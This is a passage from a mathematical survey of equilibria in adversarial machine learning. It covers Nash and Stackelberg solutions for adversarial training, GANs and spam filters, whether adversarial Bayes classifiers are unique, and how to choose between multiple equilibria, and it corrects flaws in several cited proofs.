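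Gidel and colleagues also tested the idea on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide their troops among several battlefields and good play requires randomising. Each player was a single small network that turned random noise into an allocation of troops. With three battlefields, a best-responding opponent could gain less as training approached convergence. So a network with fixed weights can play a mixed strategy if it has a source of randomness.

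The theorem requires a payoff that is linear in both players' models, which excludes adversarial training with cross-entropy. A simpler argument works for the classifier's side of that game. Cross-entropy is convex in a network's scores, so at every altered input the loss of the averaged scores is at most the average of the losses. One network that averages the scores of $K$ others therefore has an adversarial risk no higher than that of a mixture of them with the same weights. Together with the theorem of Meunier and colleagues, this implies that with capped weights and bounded inputs, the duality gap shrinks to zero as the networks become wider, as long as the adversary may randomise, but it does not establish how wide they need to be.

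The argument applies to the training loss, not the number of errors. If two networks give a positive example scores of 1 and −3, the averaged network gives it −1 and is always wrong, while a random choice between the two is right half the time.

### An existence proof and the trained network

Researchers also use mixed equilibria to justify training methods outside adversarial examples. In *DUEL*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a vision-language model. One copy, the Challenger, writes a true claim about an image and then a false claim that differs as little as possible from the true one. The other, the Solver, judges whether each claim is true. The Challenger's reward rises when the Solver's falls, and includes a bonus for keeping the two claims similar.

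Qiu and colleagues assume that both parameter sets are compact and that the payoff $V(\theta,\phi)$ is continuous in the Solver's parameters $\theta$ and the Challenger's parameters $\phi$. Glicksberg's theorem then gives an equilibrium in mixed strategies. They suggest that weight decay and gradient clipping enforce compactness in practice, but weight decay only discourages large weights, and clipping only limits the size of each step. A hard cap on the weights would satisfy the compactness assumption.

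With such a cap, the existence claim is correct, but the equilibrium consists of a distribution over Solvers and a distribution over Challengers. The proof goes on to state that

$$\max_\theta\min_\phi V(\theta,\phi)=\min_\phi\max_\theta V(\theta,\phi)$$

for single parameter vectors, and this does not follow. The earlier game with loss $(\theta-a)^2$ is a counterexample. It meets both assumptions and has a mixed equilibrium, in which the classifier plays 0 and the adversary plays −1 or 1 with equal probability, but its duality gap over pure strategies is 1.

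A language model already randomises when it samples its answer, but a single Solver in DUEL cannot easily play the whole mixed strategy, as the networks in Colonel Blotto do, because its reward depends on both the answer and the answer's probability under the Solver's own parameters. A single model that gives the same answers as the mixture, equally often, can therefore receive a different reward.

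Training produces one Solver and one Challenger, and the existence proof does not show that either is a best response to the other. Freezing one and continuing to train the other, as Farnia and Ozdaglar did with GANs, would test this more directly.

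## The case for letting one player move first

When the game has no pure Nash equilibrium, another option is to keep the single network that developers usually release and let the classifier move first. The solution is then the Stackelberg equilibrium that adversarial training searches for.

The main argument for having the developer move first is that attacks usually happen in that order. The developer fixes the weights before release, and attackers can then work on the finished model for as long as they like. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) point out in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* that adversarial training and GANs are both sequential games in their standard form. They conclude that a Nash equilibrium, a concept from simultaneous game theory, is the wrong goal for either one.

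In a zero-sum game, the leader can also choose a model that keeps its loss at or below the min-max value under every permitted attack, however much the attacker knows. No other single model guarantees a lower loss. If the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, the min-max and max-min values are equal, so moving first puts the leader at no disadvantage. This also holds in a general-sum game with a pure Nash equilibrium if the follower always has exactly one best response. The leader can commit to its part of any such equilibrium and the follower will respond with the other part, so the best commitment is at least as good for the leader as that equilibrium.

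### Existence for networks of a fixed size

Gao and colleagues prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists for networks of any fixed width and depth if every weight lies between $-E$ and $E$ and the loss is continuous. A short version of the argument uses the worst-case loss of each network,

$$\phi(\theta)=\max_a L(\theta,a).$$

For every $\theta$, each input has a most damaging permitted change, because the loss is continuous and the set of permitted changes is closed and bounded. With capped weights and one of the usual losses, the loss at every altered input changes at a limited rate as $\theta$ changes, so the worst-case loss does too, and $\phi$ is continuous. Because $\phi$ is continuous on a compact set, it has a minimum. The network at that minimum and a worst attack on it form the equilibrium.

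This argument doesn't require convexity, so it also covers games that have no pure Nash equilibrium. For example, if the classifier uses networks with a hidden layer on the three data points and the budget is 0.6, it can do no better than commit to zero weights. That network is useless as a classifier because it gives every input the same score. The theorem guarantees that the class contains a best network, but not that this network classifies well.

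### Does the margin loss give the highest accuracy?

Developers usually care about adversarial accuracy, the share of examples that a network labels correctly under every permitted change. Gao and colleagues claim that the equilibrium network has the highest adversarial accuracy in its class if the payoff is the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner. For a network with scores $z_1,\dots,z_m$ and a correct label $y$, this loss is

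$$\ell(z,y)=\max_{l\neq y} z_l-z_y.$$

It is negative exactly when the correct label has the highest score. Gao, in *Mathematical Theory of Adversarial Deep Learning*, repeats the claim.

The proof correctly shows that an attack that maximises the margin loss causes an error whenever any permitted attack can, so the adversary does just as well by maximising the margin loss as by maximising the error directly. But the proof then assumes that the network with the lowest average margin loss also makes the fewest errors. This need not be true, because very negative losses on some examples can outweigh errors on others.

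The claim is false in general, as shown by a small counterexample that does not come from the literature. Suppose 60% of the data have label 1 and lie at $x=0.2$, the other 40% have label 2 and lie at $x=0.6$, and the budget is 0.1. The network has no hidden layer and computes one linear score for each label, with all weights and biases between −1 and 1. The score for label 1 minus the score for label 2 is then $wx+b$, with $w$ and $b$ between −2 and 2, and the network chooses label 1 when this difference is positive.

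| Difference between the scores | Worst loss, label 1 | Worst loss, label 2 | Average loss | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2-2x$ | −1.4 | 1.0 | −0.44 | 60% |
| $0.8-2x$ | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.20 | 100% |

The network in the first row has the lowest average loss that the cap allows, so it is the equilibrium network. It gives every example label 1, even though another network in the class classifies all of them correctly under every attack. The margin loss keeps falling as confidence rises on examples that are already safe, and here that decrease outweighs the loss added by misclassifying the examples with label 2.

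For a finite training set, some network has the highest possible adversarial accuracy, because accuracy on $N$ examples can only be a multiple of $1/N$. But minimising the margin loss does not necessarily find such a network.

There may also be many networks with the highest adversarial accuracy. If no example is exactly on the borderline under its worst attack, a small enough change to the weights leaves every outcome the same. Gao and colleagues used such changes to improve accuracy on unaltered images. They trained two small networks on CIFAR-10 with the margin loss, then retrained them in the ordinary way while limiting how far the parameters could move. With a limit of 3%, the larger network's accuracy on unaltered images rose from 72.2% to 75.4%, while its adversarial accuracy stayed at about 40.1%. The improvement does not depend on the faulty theorem, but nothing shows that 40.1%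 was the highest adversarial accuracy this network could reach.

### A spam filter that commits first

The leader-follower approach predates its use for deep networks. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) applied it to spam filters because they doubted that an email provider could safely play a Nash strategy. A Nash strategy is safe only if, among other conditions, the sender knows nothing about the chosen filter, and spammers who can test their messages against the filter learn about it.

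In their game, the sender minimises its cost after the provider has committed to a filter, so the sender's optimisation is nested inside the provider's. Brückner and Scheffer simplify this problem for a sender that has a convex loss and can give an email any feature values. As in the Nash game, the sender's best response moves each email along the filter's weights, from $x_i$ to $x_i+\tau_i\theta$, so solving the inner problem only requires finding one number $\tau_i$ for each email.

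The simplest case is a sender whose loss is the filter's score. With equal weights on all emails, every $\tau_i$ is $-1/\rho_A$, where $\rho_A$ is the strength of the sender's penalty for altering messages. Every score then falls by $\kappa=\|\theta\|^2/\rho_A$. If the provider uses the standard loss of a support vector machine, it avoids any loss only if, before the attack, spam scores at least $1+\kappa$ and legitimate mail scores below $-(1-\kappa)$. TheSVM margin required for spam is therefore larger than the one for legitimate mail, and the difference grows as the sender's penalty weakens.

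Brückner and Scheffer tested their Stackelberg filters on the same four email collections that Brückner and colleagues later used for the Nash models, with 80 comparisons for each pair of methods. The filter that assumed a logistic loss for the sender did significantly better than Nash logistic regression in 16 periods and worse in 14. Against the ordinary support vector machine, it did better in 69 and worse in 6. The filter built for a worst-case sender did better than Nash logistic regression in only 2 periods and worse in 57. The filter's assumption about the sender's aims therefore mattered far more than who moved first. However, the people who wrote these emails had never seen the filters, so the comparison could not measure how well each filter would do against a sender who had.

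### Three orders of play

Gao and colleagues compare three games on a finite training set with capped weights and a continuous loss. If the classifier leads, the game is adversarial training. If the adversary leads, it must choose one set of altered inputs that does as much damage as possible to every network in the class, because the classifier will then pick the network that performs best on those inputs. Both games have a Stackelberg equilibrium. If the players move simultaneously, Glicksberg's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

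In their introduction, Gao and colleagues write that the payoffs fall in the order classifier leads, adversary leads, simultaneous moves. Their own proposition later in the paper puts the simultaneous game in the middle:

$$\overline V\ \ge\ V_{\text{mixed}}\ \ge\ \underline V.$$

The proposition is right. In the simultaneous game, the classifier can always play the network it would choose if it moved first, and then no attack, randomised or not, causes a loss above $\overline V$. Likewise, the adversary can always play the attack it would choose if it moved first, which guarantees a loss of at least $\underline V$.

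Their example confirms this order. The classifier chooses a row to minimise the payoff and the adversary chooses a column to maximise it. With their parameter set to 1/2, the payoffs are

| | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0 | −1/2 |
| Second classifier | −1 | 0 |

The value is 0 if the classifier moves first and −1/2 if the adversary moves first. If they move simultaneously, the classifier plays the first row with probability 2/3, the adversary plays the first column with probability 1/3, and the value is −1/3. This contradicts the ordering in the introduction, which would require −1/2 to be at least −1/3.

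The mixed value can also equal one of the other two. For networks with a hidden layer on the three data points, with a budget of 0.6, both $\overline V$ and the mixed value are $\log 2$, while $\underline V$ is lower. In that game, the classifier loses nothing by committing to one network, but the adversary does worse if it has to commit to one attack.

With mixed strategies, the order of play stops mattering under the usual compactness and continuity conditions, because the two values are equal. Jin and colleagues show how to turn the search for a good mixture into a leader-follower problem. The leader chooses $N$ networks at once and the payoff is their average loss,

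$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(\theta_i,a).$$

If $N$ is large enough, drawing one of the best $N$ networks at random is almost as good as the best mixture. The required $N$ grows roughly in proportion to the dimension of the adversary's strategy and to the inverse square of the tolerance.

### Local versions of both equilibria

Training changes the weights in small steps, so researchers also look for local Nash equilibria. In a local Nash equilibrium $(\theta^*,a^*)$, neither player can gain by slightly changing its own strategy while the other's stays fixed.

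In a sequential game, the adversary sees the classifier's new position and can respond to it. Jin and colleagues therefore define a local minimax point, at which the classifier cannot gain from a small move once the adversary has made a small adjustment in response. More precisely, there must be a function $h$ with $h(\delta)\to 0$ as $\delta\to 0$ such that, for every sufficiently small $\delta$ and all $\theta$ and $a$ within $\delta$ of $\theta^*$ and $a^*$,

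$$L(\theta^*,a)\le L(\theta^*,a^*)\le\max_{\|a'-a^*\|\le h(\delta)}L(\theta,a').$$

Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, but the reverse is not true. Jin and colleagues give the example

$$L(\theta,a)=-\theta^2+5\theta a-a^2.$$

At $(0,0)$ the adversary cannot gain by moving alone, because $L(0,a)=-a^2$. The classifier can, because $L(\theta,0)=-\theta^2$ falls in both directions, so the point is not a local Nash equilibrium. But if the classifier moves first, to some $\theta \neq 0$, the adversary's best response, $a=5\theta/2$, raises the loss to $5.25\,\theta^2$. This is worse for the classifier than the loss of 0 at $(0,0)$, so $(0,0)$ is a local minimax point.

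A game can have a Stackelberg equilibrium but no local minimax point. In the game with loss $(\theta-a)^2$, for example, the Stackelberg equilibrium puts the classifier at 0, halfway between two equally damaging attacks at −1 and 1. If the adversary is at 1 and can only adjust slightly, the classifier gains by moving towards 1. In the global game it stays at 0 because the adversary could jump to −1, but a local definition ignores such jumps. Jin and colleagues prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium is also a local minimax point if, for every $\theta$, all the adversary's local maxima are equally high and the loss is strongly concave near each of them. This condition is hard to defend for adversarial training because the separate peaks in a deep network's loss can differ in height.

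### Equilibria between Nash and Stackelberg

The proximal equilibrium of Farnia and Ozdaglar lies between the two. The follower can respond when the leader considers a different strategy, but it pays for the distance it moves. Farnia and Ozdaglar replace the payoff with

$$L_\lambda(\theta,a)=\max_{a'}\Big[L(\theta,a')-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|a'-a\|^2\Big]$$

and define a $\lambda$-proximal equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of this new game. In a GAN, $\theta$ stands for the generator and $a$ for the discriminator.

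If $\lambda$ is zero, the follower moves for free and the proximal equilibria are exactly the leader-follower solutions. As $\lambda$ grows towards infinity, the follower can hardly move and the definition approaches that of a Nash equilibrium. Raising $\lambda$ can remove equilibria but never adds any. In the last example, the point $(0,0)$ has

$$L_\lambda(\theta,0)=\Big(\frac{25}{4+2\lambda}-1\Big)\theta^2,$$

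which is never negative as long as $\lambda\le 10.5$. It is therefore a proximal equilibrium up to that value and not beyond it.

Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that, under certain conditions, the generator closest to the data forms a proximal equilibrium in both first-order and second-order Wasserstein GANs. The second-order result requires the set of optimal discriminators to be convex. They also repeated their frozen-discriminator experiment on trained GANs, this time letting the discriminator respond subject to a penalty, with $\lambda=0.1$, and both the objective and the images changed little. When they trained with the new payoff from the start, the Inception score, a common measure of image quality, rose in all four settings they tested on CIFAR-10, in one case from 5.12 to 5.72.

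The repeated experiment is consistent with a local proximal equilibrium but is not a demanding test of it. The discriminator's freedom depends on both $\lambda$ and how its distance is measured, so the value 0.1 does not measure how close these networks are to a Nash equilibrium. Proximal equilibria with a positive $\lambda$ also may not exist. The game with loss $(\theta-a)^2$ has none, because any penalty for moving $a$ from 1 to −1 gives the classifier a reason to move $\theta$ slightly towards 1.

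### Three objections to the leader-follower model

One objection is that the attacker may not see the model. In a zero-sum game, the leader's guarantee still holds, because an attacker who knows less cannot do more damage than the worst attack. But the defender may pay for protection it does not need. In the swapped table of error rates from the beginning, committing to one model gives an error rate of 0.3, compared with 0.25 for a hidden random choice:

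| | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Second classifier | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In a general-sum game, the guarantee is weaker because the leader's plan relies on the follower seeing the model and responding in its own interest. A spammer who guesses wrongly about the filter may send messages the provider did not prepare for.

Another objection is that defenders retrain after attacks, so the first model is not a final commitment. Whether retraining helps depends on which side adapts faster. Suppose each side in the table always switches to its best response to the other's latest choice, and each model or attack stays in use equally long.

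| Who adapts faster | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| Attacker responds at once | 0.35 |
| Both take equally long | 0.25 |
| Defender responds at once | 0.15 |

If the attacker responds at once, the defender alternates between error rates of 0.3 and 0.4 and would do better to keep the first model. If both take equally long to respond, retraining works better than committing to one model. A defender that responds at once is effectively the follower. Brückner and Scheffer reject models in which the adversary leads, because the adversary would have to disclose how it will change the data before the provider chooses a filter. But a provider that can retrain during a long campaign is close to that situation, since it can read the spam already arriving.

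A third objection is that even when a leader's optimum exists, it can be too hard to find. Jin and colleagues note that finding a global solution is NP-hard in general, and Brückner and Scheffer note the same for nested problems whose objectives and constraints are all linear. Researchers are still developing methods for the spam-filtering version, including those in *Solving Stackelberg prediction games using inexact hyper-gradient methods* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025). For a deep network, even checking a proposed solution is difficult, because an attack search can stop at a local maximum and underestimate $\phi(\theta)$.

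## When a game has many equilibria

An existence theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, but many games have more. In a zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same loss, and neither player has to guess which one the opponent has in mind. In a general-sum game, a wrong guess can greatly increase a player's loss.

### Why zero-sum equilibria can be exchanged

Suppose that $(\theta,a)$ and $(\theta',a')$ are both equilibria of a zero-sum game with loss $L$. Then

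$$L(\theta,a)\le L(\theta',a)\le L(\theta',a')\le L(\theta,a')\le L(\theta,a).$$

From left to right, the inequalities hold because $\theta$ is a best response to $a$, $a'$ to $\theta'$, $\theta'$ to $a'$, and $a$ to $\theta$. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal and both equilibria have the same value.

The pair $(\theta,a')$ is also an equilibrium. Its loss equals $L(\theta,a)$, the highest loss any attack can cause against $\theta$, so $a'$ is a best response to $\theta$. It also equals $L(\theta',a')$, the lowest loss any classifier can achieve against $a'$, so $\theta$ is a best response to $a'$. The same argument holds when the players randomise and $L$ is an expected loss.

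A defender who has computed one equilibrium strategy can therefore use it without knowing which equilibrium the attacker has computed. This is also roughly true for approximate equilibria. If no player can gain more than $\delta$ by deviating from either original profile, each inequality in the chain holds up to an error of $\delta$, so no player can gain more than $4\delta$ by deviating from the exchanged profile.

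The result covers only the loss that defines the game. In adversarial training, that loss is the adversarial risk, so two equilibrium classifiers can still differ in accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### Many weights for one function

A game between networks can have many equilibria. Two equilibria may have different weights that compute the same function, different functions with the same adversarial risk, or different losses.

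The least important source of multiple equilibria is that different weights can produce the same function. A developer can reorder a network's hidden units without changing its output. Doubling all the weights leading into a piecewise-linear unit, including its bias, and halving those leading out of it also leaves the output unchanged, because $\max(0,2z)=2\max(0,z)$. Any positive factor works in place of 2, so each equilibrium belongs to a continuum of equilibria unless a cap on the weights prevents this. All these networks have the same loss against every attack, so nobody has a reason to prefer one. A penalty on the size of the weights removes most of the rescaled copies but none of the reordered ones.

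### Several best classifiers under attack

Different functions can have the same adversarial risk. Suppose there are two labels, the classifier may use any decision rule, and the loss counts errors. A rule with the lowest possible adversarial risk is called an adversarial Bayes classifier, after the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest error rate without an adversary. Pydi and Jog's theorem implies that every adversarial Bayes classifier forms an equilibrium with every optimal attack.

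Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, split the adversarial risk of a rule into two parts. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that the rule labels positive. Then

$$R_\varepsilon(A)=R_0(A)+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A),$$

where $R_0(A)$ is the error rate on unaltered data. The other term is the probability of an example that the rule labels correctly but that lies within $\varepsilon$ of an input with the opposite label. Only examples near the boundary of $A$ contribute to it. Bungert and his coauthors call $\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon$ a type of perimeter because it is never negative and satisfies the inequality for unions and intersections that Pydi and Jog used. Two rules can have the same total but divide it differently. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves a similar decomposition,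 up to constant factors, for the amount by which a rule's adversarial risk exceeds the lowest ordinary error rate.

The adversarial risk satisfies the same inequality as the perimeter:

$$R_\varepsilon(A\cup B)+R_\varepsilon(A\cap B)\le R_\varepsilon(A)+R_\varepsilon(B).$$

If $A$ and $B$ both have the lowest possible risk $r$, the right side is $2r$. Neither term on the left can be below $r$, so both equal $r$, and the union and the intersection are also adversarial Bayes classifiers. Bungert and colleagues prove that minimal and maximal solutions exist, in a suitable technical sense. If the positive label means spam, the minimal solution is the most lenient of the filters with the lowest risk, and the maximal solution is the strictest.

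### Equal risk, different accuracy

In an example by Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, the best classifier is unique without an adversary but not with one. The inputs have a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. At every input left of 0, a quarter of the examples are positive, and at every input right of 0, three quarters are. Without an adversary, the best rule labels everything right of 0 positive. For any budget $\varepsilon$ up to 1/3, however, every threshold between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ has the same adversarial risk, and no rule has a lower one. With a budget of 0.2, Frank's densities give these error rates:

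| Threshold | Errors on unaltered data | Errors added by the attack | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| 0 | 25% | 15% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 10% | 40% |

A developer who looks only at adversarial risk has no reason to prefer the threshold at 0, although it makes a sixth fewer errors on unaltered data. Moving the threshold from −0.2 to 0.2 also shifts errors under attack from negative examples to positive ones. Misclassified positives rise from 12.5% to 27.5% of all examples, while misclassified negatives fall from 27.5% to 12.5%.

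Some rules between these thresholds are worse than others. Suppose a rule alternates between the two labels in very thin stripes from −0.2 to 0.2. An example that can reach the striped region can always reach a stripe with the wrong label, so the adversarial risk rises to about 55%.

Frank uses this contrast to define uniqueness. Two adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if every rule that agrees with both wherever they agree also has the lowest possible adversarial risk. The solution is unique up to degeneracy if all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense. The thresholds at −0.2 and 0.2 are not equivalent, because the striped rule agrees with both wherever they agree but has a higher adversarial risk.

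Under attack, two rules that differ only on a set of probability zero can't be treated as the same, as they usually are. For example, changing a rule that labels every input negative so that it labels rational numbers positive leaves its ordinary error rate the same when the data have a density. But the adversary can now cause an error on every negative example by moving it a tiny distance to a rational number.

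For data with a density and a positive budget, Frank proves that two other conditions are equivalent to uniqueness up to degeneracy:

- All adversarial Bayes classifiers have the same rate of false positives under attack, or they all have the same rate of false negatives.
- Some optimal attack leaves zero probability on inputs where the two labels are equally likely.

The second condition connects uniqueness to the game. In the threshold example, the adversary can shift the positive examples between −0.2 and 0.4 to the left by 0.2, and the negative examples between −0.4 and 0.2 to the right by 0.2. The two labels are then equally common everywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. The adversary can also spread out the remaining examples so that positive ones remain the majority to the right of 0.2 and negative ones to the left of −0.2. Against this attack, every threshold between −0.2 and 0.2 does equally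 well, and no other rule does better. According to the theorem, every optimal attack on these data creates such ties.

Even when the optimal rule is unique up to degeneracy, its equivalent versions can differ in accuracy on unaltered data. In another of Frank's examples, the negative data points, which make up 10% of the total, lie between −1/4 and 1/4, and the positive points fill the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. With a budget of 1/8, labelling everything positive is optimal. Labelling the stretch from −1/8 to 1/8 negative is also optimal, because no positive point can reach this stretch and the adversary can move the negative points out of it. The two rules are equivalent up to degeneracy, but on unaltered data the first has an error rate of 10% and the second 5%. The formula for this difference in Frank's paper, $\tfrac25(1-4\varepsilon)$, gives 20 percentage points here. That must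 be a slip, because labelling everything positive causes only 10% errors. The densities in the example give $\tfrac1{10}(1-4\varepsilon)$.

### How often uniqueness fails

Frank works out several one-dimensional cases completely. There, every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent to one made up of intervals longer than $2\varepsilon$, separated by gaps longer than $2\varepsilon$. If the densities $p_1$ of positive and $p_0$ of negative examples are continuous, a left endpoint $b$ of such an interval must satisfy

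$$p_1(b+\varepsilon)=p_0(b-\varepsilon),$$

and a similar equation holds at right endpoints. These equations leave a short list of candidates in typical cases, and comparing their risks identifies the best ones.

For two bell curves of equal size and width, the midpoint between their centres is the only solution if the budget is less than half the distance between the centres. With a larger budget, there are two non-equivalent solutions, one that labels everything positive and one that labels everything negative. Both have an adversarial risk of 1/2, but if they were used as spam filters, one would block all mail and the other would block none.

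In another example, where two thirds of the data are positive, uniqueness fails only at a budget of $\sqrt{3/2}-1$, or about 0.22. At that budget, a threshold rule and a rule that labels everything positive both have an adversarial risk of 1/3. On unaltered data, a direct calculation gives error rates of about 22% for the threshold rule and 33% for the constant one. Frank observes that uniqueness often fails at only a few budgets when one label is more common than the other. Why this happens is an open question, and much of the theory in higher dimensions is also unresolved.

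*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) proves that, under regularity conditions on the data, the boundary of every adversarial Bayes classifier lies within a distance controlled by $\varepsilon$ of the ordinary Bayes classifier's boundary. When the budget is small, any two solutions must therefore be close to each other. This does not apply in regions that no example can reach even after an attack, where a classifier may assign any label. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) notes the same freedom in an example with three classes.

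Non-uniqueness can also undermine training with a smooth loss. A loss is adversarially consistent if driving the adversarial loss to its minimum always drives the adversarial error rate to its minimum. Frank reports that, for data with a density, convex losses are adversarially consistent exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The proof is in a follow-up, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), and *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) builds on it.

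In the threshold example, with the logistic loss and a budget of 0.2, one optimal choice is a score of 0 everywhere between −0.2 and 0.2, because the attack balances the labels there. If the scores instead alternate between tiny positive and negative values, the loss hardly changes, but their signs produce the striped rule, whose adversarial risk is about 55% instead of 40%.

### Two equilibria with different costs

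In a general-sum game, both players' costs can depend on which equilibrium they play. Suppose an email provider chooses between a light and a strict filter, and a spammer chooses between plain and disguised spam. Each cell gives the provider's cost, then the spammer's.

| | Plain spam | Disguised spam |
|---|---|---|
| Light filter | 1, 1 | 5, 2 |
| Strict filter | 2, 5 | 3, 3 |

The light filter with plain spam is an equilibrium, because switching to the strict filter would raise the provider's loss from 1 to 2, and disguising the spam would raise the sender's loss from 1 to 2. The strict filter with disguised spam is also an equilibrium, because either player's loss would rise from 3 to 5 if that player alone changed strategy. Both players prefer the equilibrium with the light filter, where each has a loss of 1 instead of 3.

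These equilibria are not interchangeable. Each player can play its part of an equilibrium, and one of them can still end up with the highest cost in the table, which is 5. This happens to the provider if it expects plain spam and uses the light filter, while the sender expects a strict filter and disguises the spam. It happens to the sender if the provider uses the strict filter and the sender sends plain spam.

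The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which the provider uses the light filter with probability 2/3 and the sender sends plain spam with probability 2/3. Each has an expected cost of 7/3. Randomising guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but it does not solve the coordination problem, because the players' choices still fail to match four times out of nine.

### Restarting the spam game

The uniqueness theorem of Brückner and colleagues rules out such cases when the penalties in their spam game are strong enough. With equal weights on all emails, the theorem requires $\rho_C\ge 1/\rho_A$, where $\rho_C$ and $\rho_A$ set the strength of the provider's and the sender's penalties. Brückner and colleagues also tested the game with penalties too weak for the theorem to apply.

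For each setting of the two penalties, they drew 400 emails at random, ran both of their algorithms on those emails from different random starting points, and measured the distance between the two resulting weight vectors. They repeated this procedure ten times. If the game has only one equilibrium and both algorithms converge, the distance should shrink to the limit of numerical accuracy.

| Provider's penalty | Result |
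|---|---|
| Exactly at the bound, or twice as large | Same equilibrium every time |
| Too small by a factor of 2 or 4 | Same equilibrium every time |
| Too small by a much larger factor | Some runs fail to converge or head for different equilibria |

The paper's text and figure legend both give factors of 2 and 4, but they differ on the larger factors. The text gives 8 and 16, while the legend gives penalties of $2^{-4}$ and $2^{-6}$ times the bound, which are factors of 16 and 64. The legend is probably right because it labels the plotted curves directly.

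The theorem's bound is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary, so the results for factors of 2 and 4 do not contradict it. Brückner and colleagues conclude that in these cases either the equilibrium is still unique or a second one is unlikely to be found. The plots for Nash logistic regression cover four values of $\rho_A$, giving 80 comparisons at these two factors. If every game had a second equilibrium that attracted 1% of the starting points, all 80 would still agree about one time in five. So the experiment makes a second equilibrium unlikely if many starting points would lead to it, but not if only a few would.

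The experiment also measured distances between filters, not payoffs, so it supports the warning that the two players may compute different equilibria but does not show how much worse they would do as a result.

### When only the attacker's payoff varies

A general-sum game can also have many equilibria that all give one player the same expected payoff. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) studies a defender who sees a user's behaviour and must decide whether to flag the user as an attacker. With probability $p$ the user is an attacker, who chooses among finitely many behaviours. Otherwise the user is honest, and their behaviour follows a known distribution.

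An attacker who chooses behaviour $v$ earns a reward $R(v)$, even if the defender flags it, but then also pays a detection cost $c_d$. If $U_A$ is the attacker's payoff, the defender's is

$$U_D=-U_A-F,$$

where $F$ is the cost of flagging honest users. The game is not zero-sum because the attacker does not benefit from these false alarms.

The defender's loss from false alarms, $F$, depends only on the honest users and the defender's choice, so the attacker cannot influence it. Adding $F$ to the attacker's payoff would therefore leave its best responses unchanged and make the game zero-sum. The original game thus has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. They all give the defender the same payoff $U_D$, and a defender strategy from one equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with an attacker strategy from any other. The attacker's payoff in the original game is $-U_D-F$, so it is higher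 in equilibria with fewer false alarms.

Dritsoula and colleagues also show that the defender needs only threshold rules, which flag every behaviour whose reward to an attacker is high enough. The defender usually has to choose the threshold at random. Over most of the range, the probability of each threshold is proportional to the step in reward at that threshold, which keeps the attacker indifferent between behaviours.

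A small example of their model, with numbers chosen for illustration, has a continuum of equilibria. Half of the users are attackers, who can choose an attack with a reward of 1 or one with a reward of 2. Honest users produce each of the two behaviours half the time, and both the detection cost and the cost of a false alarm are 2. In every equilibrium, the attacker also chooses each behaviour half the time. The defender's strategy can lie anywhere between these two extremes:

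| | Lenient | Harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging the weaker attack | 0 | 1/2 |
| Chance of flagging the stronger attack | 1/2 | 1 |
| Honest users flagged | 25% | 75% |
| Attacker's payoff | 1 | 0 |
| Defender's payoff | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The defender is indifferent, but the harsh strategy flags three times as many honest users. If the defender's payoff understates the harm that false alarms do to these users, the choice of strategy matters more than the payoff indicates.

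This continuum depends on a false alarm costing exactly 2. If it costs slightly less, only the harsh strategy remains an equilibrium, and if it costs slightly more, only the lenient one does. Near that point, a small error in estimating the cost hardly changes the defender's payoff but can change the attacker's from 0 to 1.

The results also assume that the defender gains from detection exactly what the attacker loses, and that the attacker keeps the reward after detection. Dritsoula and colleagues consider this reasonable for fake news or malicious apps, which do harm before anyone removes them, but concede that it does not fit a spam filter that blocks a message before the user sees it. Without this structure, equilibria may not be interchangeable, as in the table with the light and strict filters.

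### Choosing between equilibria

In a zero-sum game, the defender can choose among equilibrium strategies using criteria that are not part of the game. Frank suggests choosing carefully among the adversarial Bayes classifiers to reduce the conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy. This is safe because each of these classifiers is a best response to any equilibrium strategy the attacker plays. However, it is difficult to find more than one of them for a real network.

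In a general-sum game, a player needs a theory of what its opponent will do, and the choice between the two filters depends on that theory. If the provider can commit first and the sender sees the filter, the provider should choose the light one. The sender then sends plain spam, and both have a loss of 1. Without commitment, a provider that wants to limit its worst possible loss should choose the strict filter, because its loss is then at most 3, while with the light filter it can reach 5. A sender that reasons the same way will disguise the spam.

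John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of equilibrium selection (1988) makes the second argument more precise with the concept of risk dominance. In a game like this one, where the two players are in the same position, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategies do better against an opponent who chooses each option half the time. Here that is the strict filter with disguised spam, because the light filter is worthwhile only if the probability of plain spam is above 2/3. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that slight private uncertainty about the payoffs can lead players to the risk-dominant equilibrium even if both prefer another.

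Allowing for mistakes supports the same conclusion. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better options more often but not always. In the standard logit version, a sensitivity parameter sets how strongly they respond to differences in cost. At a sensitivity of 1, the filter game has only one such equilibrium, in which the provider uses the light filter about 20% of the time. As the sensitivity rises, this equilibrium approaches the strict filter with disguised spam.

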